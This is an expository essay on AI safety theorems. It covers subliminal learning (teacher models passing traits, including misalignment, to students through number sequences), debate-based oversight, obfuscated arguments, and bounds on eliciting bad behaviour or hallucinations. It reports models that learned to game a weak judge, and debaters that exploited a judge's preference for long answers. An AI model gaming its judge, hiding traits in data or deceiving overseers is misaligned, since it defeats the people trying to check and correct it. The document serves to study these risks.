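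Du, Kong and Srikant report that in their experiments PD-DPO did better than the Safe RLHF model on a benchmark of truthful answers, but worse on the main safety benchmark. They point out that Safe RLHF needs much more memory, which is a good practical reason to consider PD-DPO. They also count Safe RLHF's lack of a guarantee as a disadvantage. But the guarantee for PD-DPO doesn't cover the models they tested, so it gives a developer no reason to expect those models to be safer.

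## The one-step theorem on subliminal learning

The theorem on subliminal learning describes only the first step of training, whereas the equivalence proof for DPO describes the end, when the policy has reached its optimum. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model (the teacher) to another (the student) through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported it in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a language model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the model without those instructions then trained on the numbers and came to prefer owls too.

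Misaligned behavior can spread in the same way. Developers often train models on other models' outputs, and a filter that looks for harmful text won't catch a harmful trait hidden in a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that seems to explain the effect for any student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher.

### The derivation

Suppose teacher and student both start at parameters $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + D$. The student then learns to match some of the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which need have nothing to do with what the teacher learned. Let $J$ be the matrix of output gradients at $\theta_0$, in which each row lists how fast one output changes with each parameter. If $D$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $JD$. The gradient of half the squared error is then $-J^\top JD$,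 and a gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\eta J^\top JD$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

$$D\cdot(\eta J^\top JD) = \eta\,\|JD\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student does not move away from the teacher on this first step, whatever the inputs. The inner product is zero only if $JD=0$, meaning the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the theorem this way and describe it as a local statement about what happens near the shared start.

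A student can move toward the teacher overall while moving away from a particular trait. For example, if a network has two parameters and one output, with $J=(3,1)$ and $D=(1,-2)$, the teacher's output changes by $3-2=1$ and the student moves in proportion to $(3,1)$. This movement has a positive inner product with $D$, but it raises the student's second parameter, while the teacher's fell. If the trait depended only on the second parameter, the student would move away from it.

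This can't happen if the teacher took a single gradient step on the trait's own loss. $D$ then points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest, so a small enough student step whose inner product with $D$ is positive also lowers it. Cloud and colleagues' analysis idealizes the teacher in this way, as Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, but real teachers take many steps.

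### What the theorem leaves open

Students also take many steps. If $J$ stayed fixed, as it does in the kernel limit of infinitely wide networks, every later step would also have a non-negative inner product with $D$, provided the step size was small. In an ordinary network $J$ changes as the student moves, so a non-negative inner product at the first step doesn't guarantee one at later steps. A large $D$ causes a similar problem even at the first step, because $JD$ is then a poor estimate of how the teacher's outputs changed.

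The theorem also depends on the optimizer. Adam's first step moves every parameter by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the example above, the student would move in proportion to $(1,1)$, and the inner product with $D$ would be $1-2=-1$. A single step of Adam can therefore move the student away from the teacher even when every other assumption holds.

Language models add two complications. First, the student usually trains on text sampled from the teacher, not on the teacher's output probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the average step over all possible samples still has a non-negative inner product with $D$, but the step from a particular batch may not, and filtering the samples changes the average. Second, and more fundamentally, the teacher in most of these experiments is the student network with an instruction added to its system prompt (the text that precedes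 a conversation). Its parameters haven't changed, so $D$ is zero and the theorem as stated doesn't apply.

Even where the theorem applies, it sets no lower limit on the size of the effect, so it doesn't show whether anyone would notice the trait.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Subliminal learning also occurs in small image classifiers, where researchers can measure the gradients directly. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports an experiment run with 100 random seeds. The network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on labeled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial parameters and learned to match the three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It was never trained on a digit image or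 a label, yet on average it classified 55.28% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient of its loss on real digits throughout training, which took roughly 300 steps. The inner product of the two gradients was positive on 78.1% of steps. Their average cosine was only 0.0075, which corresponds to a nearly perpendicular angle of 89.6 degrees.

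To test whether such a slight alignment mattered, they subtracted the part of the student's gradient that lay along the digit gradient whenever the inner product was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the theorem's mechanism, even though the theorem assumes a single step of plain gradient descent and the students trained for more than one step with Adam. But because the intervention left negative inner products alone, the altered training also pushed somewhat against digit recognition. Removing the component in both directions would have been a cleaner test.

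Kitkana and Arora also tried a defense called liminal training, which keeps the student's outputs near their starting values early in training and then gradually loosens that constraint. Other researchers had found that it suppressed trait transfer in small language models. Here it weakened the alignment in the first epoch, but the student still reached 48.97%.

### How far the teacher moves and how much the student can see

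Zhang and Chen tested the assumption that $D$ is small by training teachers at different learning rates, using both ordinary networks and simulated quantum neural networks. As the teachers moved farther from their initial parameters, the students' accuracy on digits first rose, because the teachers had learned more, and then fell. Zhang and Chen attribute the fall to the linear approximation breaking down.

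A second experiment tested what happens when the student can see little of the teacher's change. The teacher already recognized both digits and pictures of clothing, and Zhang and Chen trained it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. To estimate how much of the swap was visible there, they computed

$$\chi = \frac{g\cdot D_{\text{pub}}}{g\cdot D},$$

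where $g$ is the gradient for the hidden behavior and $D_{\text{pub}}$ is, roughly, the smallest parameter change that reproduces $JD$. In the two-parameter example, $D_{\text{pub}}$ is $(0.3, 0.1)$. A trait that depends on the first parameter would have $\chi=0.3$, and one that depends on the second would have $\chi=-0.05$.

| Network | $\chi$ | Student's swap rate as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
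| Convolutional | about 0 | about 0 |
| Small fully connected | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Quantum (simulated) | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The measure ranked the three kinds of network correctly, though the fully connected student acquired far more of the swap than expected from $\chi$. Computing $\chi$ requires knowing the hidden behavior and how the teacher's parameters changed, so it can only help explain a transfer that is already known.

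### The kernel account

Li and colleagues recast the theorem in terms of outputs instead of parameters. Suppose the teacher takes one gradient step on a digit $x$, and the student then takes one step to match the auxiliary outputs on a noise image $u$. The student's digit outputs on $x$ change by about

$$-\eta\,\eta_T\,MM^\top\nabla\ell, \qquad M = W_z\,K(x,u)\,W_h^\top.$$

Here $\eta_T$ is the teacher's step size and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$ with respect to the digit outputs. $W_z$ and $W_h$ convert the last hidden layer into digit outputs and auxiliary outputs, respectively, and $K$ is a tangent kernel for that hidden layer. Since $v^\top MM^\top v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$, the student's loss on $x$ can't rise to first order.

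The same argument leads to further predictions. The rank of $M$ is at most the number of auxiliary outputs, so a student with very few should learn less. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steeply with the number of auxiliary outputs and leveled off between five and ten. They also predicted that noise would work better than real digit images, because it activates a wider range of hidden features, and it did. A student with the teacher's starting parameters reached 75.16% accuracy, compared with 9.52% for one with different starting parameters.

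For training over many steps, Li and colleagues split the student's change into a persistent helpful term, a term for gradient drift, and a term for interference from other training examples. If the last two average out to zero, the helpful term accumulates, which would explain the weak but lasting alignment that Kitkana and Arora found. Li and colleagues assume this averaging but don't prove it.

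Their extension to language models is looser. They argue that the output layer passes on everything in the hidden layer because the vocabulary is so large, but the calculation treats the output weights as random, and trained weights are far from random. They did find strong transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat as its favorite animal 91.1% of the time, up from 3.1%. The rate was 63.1% when the teacher's prompts contained random gibberish instead, and 34.3% when they contained medical questions. The low figure for medical questions fits the idea that varied inputs transmit more, but it's less clear why numbers led to more transfer than gibberish.

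### Optimizers and low-rank training in language models

The main experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) use the same Qwen model and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank limits how complicated that correction can be. In one set of six runs, an average of 67.7% of the student's answers named the cat, up from 2.0% before training. Qwen models of other sizes barely changed when trained on the same numbers, and preferences didn't pass between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another developer.

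The theorem gives a condition under which the student moves toward the teacher, but it doesn't rule out transfer when that condition fails. It therefore doesn't predict failures like these, though people sometimes take them as confirmation of it. In fact, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case of transfer between model families through filtered records of agents' actions.

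The results on optimizers are more awkward for the theorem. When Blank and colleagues replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the preference didn't transfer, even after they adjusted the learning rate so that SGD reached a similar training loss. It also didn't transfer under full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change, in any of the three models they tried. So the effect appeared with Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover, but not with SGD, the kind of optimizer it does cover. The theorem allows the first step toward the teacher to be arbitrarily small, so these results don't contradict it. But someone who used it to choose which training runs to worry about would have chosen the wrong ones.

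Blank and colleagues attribute SGD's failure to a small fraction of LoRA parameters whose very large gradients drown out the weak signal from the teacher. Adam shrinks the updates to those parameters. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled explanation for why this rescaling is necessary.

Subliminal learning may not depend on the choice of optimizer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found about as much transfer with SGD as with Adam, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result using the same settings. Both groups agree that full fine-tuning eliminates the effect.

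Nief and colleagues also found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the rank. In one set of runs, the preference for cats peaked at 39.0% at rank 8 and fell to 1.4% at rank 128, below the untrained model's 9.5%. The preference for wolves peaked at rank 32. The system prompt also mattered. The rank-8 student that chose cats 39.0% of the time had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and with an empty prompt it chose them only 2.6% of the time. The theorem gives no reason to expect these patterns.

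However, subliminal learning may not be just a quirk of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior, for example toward talking about cats. Blank and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is mostly the student learning such a vector. They averaged the change that the cat-loving prompt made to the model's activations to get a teacher vector, and averaged the change that fine-tuning made to get a student vector. The two vectors were closely aligned.

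Adding the student vector to the original model made it favor cats without any training. Undoing the shift along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of its preference. Students trained on numbers that the teacher wrote with the teacher vector removed acquired almost no preference.

This account can predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how well the teacher vector alone could induce the preference in Qwen, and how much of the preference students acquired from the corresponding numbers. The two measures had a correlation of 0.75. The vector had no effect for four of the animals, and none of those preferences transferred.

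The account doesn't extend to the digit classifiers, where subliminal learning works with plain SGD and with all parameters free to change. Adding a fixed vector to a layer is the same as changing the layer's biases (the constants it adds to its outputs). When Blank and colleagues trained only a digit student's biases, its accuracy stayed near chance. The toy experiment and the language-model experiments may therefore involve different mechanisms, in which case confirming the theorem on digits provides little evidence about language models.

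Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute the account for language models too. They used two kinds of teacher, one with a system prompt and one with an added steering vector. Students of the steered teachers imitated the vector, but students of the prompted teachers showed little sign of the vector even though they acquired the preference. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests to talk about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the change that the system prompt made while the model worked on number sequences.

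That can't explain another of their results, in which they froze the student and trained only a single vector, added at one layer. This transferred the preference better than LoRA did when the data came from steered teachers, but didn't transfer it reliably when the data came from prompted teachers. A prompt may have effects at many layers that no single vector can reproduce, at least in the two models they studied.

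Hadley and Gultepe think accidental connections in the weights carry the signal. When they added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The theorem is compatible with this, since it requires shared gradients but doesn't require them to be meaningful. They ran only one version of the noise test and caution that noise may not drive the effect in unaltered models.

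Even the basic results differ between laboratories. Llama-3.1-8B students of prompted teachers chose the target animal almost 100% of the time in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, while Nief and colleagues saw nearly no effect in the same model. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as much data and searched for the best training settings, which may account for the difference.

### A theorem for many steps

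Liu and colleagues offer a theorem that covers prompted teachers, sampled text and many steps. They score each of the teacher's responses by how much more probable it is, on a log scale, under the trait prompt than under neutral prompts. For responses sampled from the prompted teacher, the expected score equals an average KL divergence, so it can't be negative. This part of the theorem needs no idealized assumptions, but it applies only to the data.

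The part about training is much weaker. It splits the student's total movement along a trait direction into an accumulated signal $S$ and a remainder $N$, and concludes that the movement is positive if $S > |N|$. That is true of any two numbers, so all the evidence has to come from measuring whether $S$ exceeds $|N|$.

In those measurements, a response's score correlated only weakly with its effect on a single training step (0.05 to 0.27) but strongly with the student's movement after 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85). This looks like a small signal building up over time, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The first set comes from 1,000 individual responses. The second comes from ten students, each trained on a group of responses with similar scores, and grouping alone removes much of the noise. Liu and colleagues got better evidence by penalizing movement along the trait direction during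 training. This cut the rate of malicious responses that students picked up from a misaligned teacher from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

### How much the theorem adds

This theorem's conclusion was surprising, unlike that of the proof that wide networks can reach zero training loss. Before 2025, a reader might have given only a 10% chance that a student would learn to recognize digits by copying a teacher's meaningless outputs on noise, even if the two shared initial weights and the student was trained in small steps. With $p=0.1$ and a credence of 0.9 in the bridging premise, the theorem would raise belief by 0.81. For a language model trained with LoRA and Adam on a prompted teacher's outputs, a credence of 0.05 in that premise would be generous, so the gain is less than 0.05. Most of the reason to expect subliminal learning in language models comes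 from the experiments.

The theorem and the digit experiment each refute the general claim that training data can't transmit a trait it never mentions, so filtering data by meaning doesn't guarantee that a trait won't be transmitted. Neither result shows whether a particular dataset is dangerous. To find out, a developer has to fine-tune a copy of the student on the data and test it for the trait, using the optimizer, rank and system prompt planned for the real run. A clean result at rank 128 would be weak evidence that a run at rank 8 is safe.

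## Complexity theorems about AI debate

Testing a model for a trait works only if people can recognize the trait in its answers. Some answers are too complicated for people to check directly, such as a very long proof or a large change to software. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about such an answer in front of a human judge, and that developers train both to win. This helps only if lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. The paper supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. A proof is attractive because experiments with current debaters may not predict how more capable ones will behave.

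### How one disputed branch settles a large question

The theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual definition of "fast" in complexity theory. If a single adviser gives this judge a written proof, the judge can settle any question in the class NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are fast to check. For example, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution.

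PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP, and theorists believe it is much larger. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when there is a limit on the number of moves. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so a full written strategy could be enormously long.

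According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge that reaches the right answer if two players debate optimally for a polynomial number of turns. The proof relies on a textbook result that any PSPACE question $q$ can be written as

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots),$$

where $H$ is a fast check. In words, Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on until $H$ accepts. The players choose the moves, and the judge runs $H$ once at the end.

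Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then disputes one of the counts, and she splits that half.

| Round | Alice's claims | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7: 4, 8–15: 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–11: 1, 12–15: 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
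| 3 | 12–13: 1, 14–15: 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14: 0, 15: 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of claims adds up to the disputed total, then checks that 15 is not prime, so Bob wins. The debate followed one path through a tree with 16 numbers at the bottom. For all the numbers up to 100 bits long, a debate would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had given the true count at every step, Bob would have had no false claim to dispute.

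(The comparison with NP assumes that the single adviser just hands over a proof. A judge who can ask a single all-powerful adviser random questions can also verify anything in PSPACE, by a classic theorem known as IP = PSPACE.)

### What the theorem assumes

The players must be optimal. Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false, even if finding out means counting the primes himself.

The judge must be right about every small question that a debate can end on, because a dishonest player can steer the debate toward any question the judge gets wrong. The theorem also assumes a judge chosen to suit the problem, whereas human judges have their own biases. Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a sound argument against something they already believe.

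Finally, the question must divide into smaller questions that have definite answers. Many questions about values or plans may not.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only". Specialists also learned little from the theorem that they didn't already expect, since its proof cites a textbook ($p$ in the earlier formula was close to 1). The theorem was more useful as a list of conditions to test.

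Their experiment tested the first two conditions on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, using a search program to approximate optimal play, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9.

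### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described trials in which people played the debaters and the judge. At first, dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous wording. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that doesn't know which branch the debate has followed. They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

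Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose $N$ is the product of two huge secret primes. Both players can run a fast test showing that $N$ is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She splits her claim into two parts, that $N$ has no factor between 2 and some number $X$ and that it has none between $X$ and $\sqrt N$. One of these is false. If Bob could always tell which, he could find a factor of $N$ by repeated halving, but nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number when it is 2,048 bits long. If he guesses, he has to be right about 1,000 times in a row.

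An optimal Bob would simply factor $N$, so the theorem is still true. But its conclusion fails when the players are merely very capable.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because an honest debater could explain why factoring is hard. They were more worried about physics, because they thought a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and a judge couldn't tell it from an honest one. The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any of many steps could ruin them. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often trained models would argue this way.

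### Debates between players with limited computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first appeared in 2023) drops the assumption that the players have unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest player needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. For a large software change, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works.

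*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) avoids this by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. If she is right about the direction of the error, she earns points in proportion to its size. A human decides the last round.

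Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, it is off by about 0.01. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and Alice gains almost nothing unless she can find an error in his probabilities.

The drawback is that Bob can also be vague about a sound argument. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$,

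$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

This has to hold for every $\epsilon$, however the errors are correlated. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of those studies are wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. For a proof that needs all of its 100 steps, $\rho$ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step gives no guarantee that the proof is right.

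With $q$ subclaims, $\rho$ is at most $q$, because the chance that at least one is wrong is at most $q\epsilon$. So every argument is stable to some degree, and the important quantity is the gap between $\rho$ and $q$.

The main theorem has two parts, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims:

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is $\rho$-stable, she can guarantee an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does.
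- **Soundness:** For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy of limited size that holds her average payoff to at most $a/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$. Here $a$ is the fraction of questions she answers correctly, and $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't profit on average.

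With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/256. If she is wrong half the time, Bob can hold her to 1/512 plus $\eta$, so $\eta$ must be below about 0.002 to distinguish the two cases. With ten subclaims per level and $\eta = 0.001$, the theorem bounds the size of Bob's strategy at about $10^{17}$ times the length of the question, ignoring constants. Bob might need a far smaller strategy in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

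Soundness is also an existence theorem. The proof builds Bob's strategy using a procedure that requires the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure, so training has to find the strategy some other way. Bob's strategy also requires access to Alice's, which is a reasonable assumption if both players are copies of one model but not if Alice is much more capable.

The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Three coauthors on the revision found and fixed the error.

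Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. One debater writes out a computation, the other points to one step, and the judge checks that step. For a computation with a million steps, this takes about 23 bits, 20 to locate the step and 3 to check it. But the proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

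### Experiments with human and model judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. With debate, accuracy rose from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. Debaters in both studies could show the judge verified quotations, so the design itself met part of the assumption that the judge gets small questions right.

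Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge. This setup is closer to the theorem's, where the debaters' only advantage over the judge is computation. In these experiments, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Other researchers tested whether judges become more accurate as debaters improve. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports training a model to win debates about hidden texts. Julian Michael, who worked on the study, said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only method tested in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debater got stronger. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a fixed skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system,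 but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. The theorem would predict no such decline if its assumptions held.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested the assumption about the judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In experiments with 507 people in total, judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic, by design. A single adviser produced no improvement. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

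Debate helped people, but more than 40% of their final answers were still wrong. These debates lasted three turns each and didn't have to end on a question small enough for the judge to check, so the result is weak evidence about how judges would do under the conditions the theorem assumes.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge answers. One model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the judge decided whether it was right. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Compared with a single adviser, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers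 and the judge checked whether the criticism was correct.

In the experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. But the theorem's power comes from the number of rounds. An answer and one critique correspond to only the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies inside PSPACE. The experiment is therefore evidence that critics are useful, but not that long debates can settle much harder questions.

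In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training leads to honest play. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that this judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. When they weakened the judge, adding a rebuttal helped, which is some evidence that extra rounds can matter.

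Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Even a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned slowly. With these judges, then, arguing for the truth isn't automatically an advantage.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about equilibrium play. The theorem's corollary guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly at equilibrium. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that guarantee requires the players to be within about 0.00004 of their best possible payoffs, and no theorem guarantees that gradient descent gets that close.

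### Stability in real arguments

None of these experiments measured $\rho$, and no one appears to have published a measurement of it for real arguments. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the question of when practical debates are stable. They suggest that conclusions drawn from many pieces of evidence may be stable, while mathematical proofs may not be.

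The closest evidence is from Barnes and Christiano's physics questions, and it is discouraging. The honest arguments had around 30 steps with less than half of each written out, and many of those steps were essential, so $\rho$ was probably close to its maximum. However, physics derivations resemble proofs, and $\rho$ might be lower for medical or historical arguments.

Measuring $\rho$ looks feasible for small arguments. For example, an argument with ten subclaims has 1,023 combinations of subclaims that can fail. Once reviewers decide which combinations would overturn the conclusion, a linear program gives $\rho$. Researchers could do this for a sample of medical reviews, legal arguments and software changes.

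The result would affect how many debates training requires. With three levels and ten subclaims per level, developers would need on the order of 64 debates to get a useful training signal if $\rho$ is 4. If $\rho$ is 10, they would need about 1,000, as many as if Bob challenged subclaims at random.

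## Theorems that alignment or truthfulness is impossible

The debate theorems give conditions under which oversight would work. Other theorems state that some form of safety is impossible, and people often cite them as if they were conclusive. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) note that an online encyclopedia and a journalist have both presented such proofs as a basic limit on language models.

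A negative theorem usually has the form "for every system, there is an input on which it fails". This refutes any claim of perfect safety. But developers want to know whether a system will fail often enough to matter, and the theorem doesn't show that, because the failing input may never come up.

### Prompts that bring out a rare behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training that makes a bad behavior rare without removing it. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2024.) They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

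$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

$P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$ before any prompt. The theorem also assumes that the average score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt, and that $P_-$ is distinguishable from $P_+$. Distinguishable means that the expected KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence is more than $\beta$, however many sentences $P_-$ has produced.

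Under these assumptions, for every $\epsilon > 0$ there exists a prompt of about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences after which the model's average score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. A prompt shifts weight toward whichever component makes that prompt more probable, and each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by about $e^\beta$. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, $\beta$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of 3.5 sentences. Making the bad component another million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences.

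The abstract states the result for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", which is broader than the theorem. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and produce a bad sentence one time in a thousand, independently each time. The behavior has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no persistently bad component. If it had a component with weight $\alpha$ that always misbehaved, the probability of $n$ bad sentences in a row would be at least $\alpha$ for every $n$, but here that probability is $0.001^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

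Applying the theorem to a real model requires assuming that the model treats its prompt as evidence about which of two persistent characters is speaking. This isn't far-fetched, since language models do adapt to context. But the assumption fails for a model that recovers after reading bad text, or for a system that ends the conversation when it detects such text.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using traits such as agreeableness. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned toward the bad behavior as a stand-in for $P_-$. The divergence between the stand-in and the chat model stayed above about 20 as the text got longer, which is what distinguishability requires. They estimated from the chat model's predictions that it would start to misbehave after about three sentences, and its behavior score fell at roughly that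 length. A protective instruction at the start delayed the fall by about one sentence. This is decent evidence for the mechanism in one model, though they made the three-sentence estimate using the same kind of prompts as in the test.

They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the model before RLHF. They conjecture from this that RLHF might make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out. For example, suppose training reduces $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a trillion but raises $\beta$ from 4 to 20. The formula's leading term, $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$, then falls from 1.7 sentences to 1.4.

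Some common defenses only lengthen the prompt needed to elicit harmful behavior. Best-of-N sampling by behavior score adds $\ln N/\beta$ sentences, or about 1.4 for a thousand replies at $\beta = 5$. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory. But their formula gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest harmful prompt, so prompts below that limit could still be harmful.

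By 2023, users had found many prompts that made chatbots misbehave. A reader who knew this would have put $p$ in the earlier formula near 1, so the theorem could add little to their confidence that such prompts exist. The result that the prompts' length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$ is more surprising.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often some language models hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. The bound covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, but not arithmetic or other facts that follow from rules.

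The model must also be calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability must, on average, appear in real text with that same probability. The theorem assumes that the training documents are independent draws, contain no errors and state at most one fact each.

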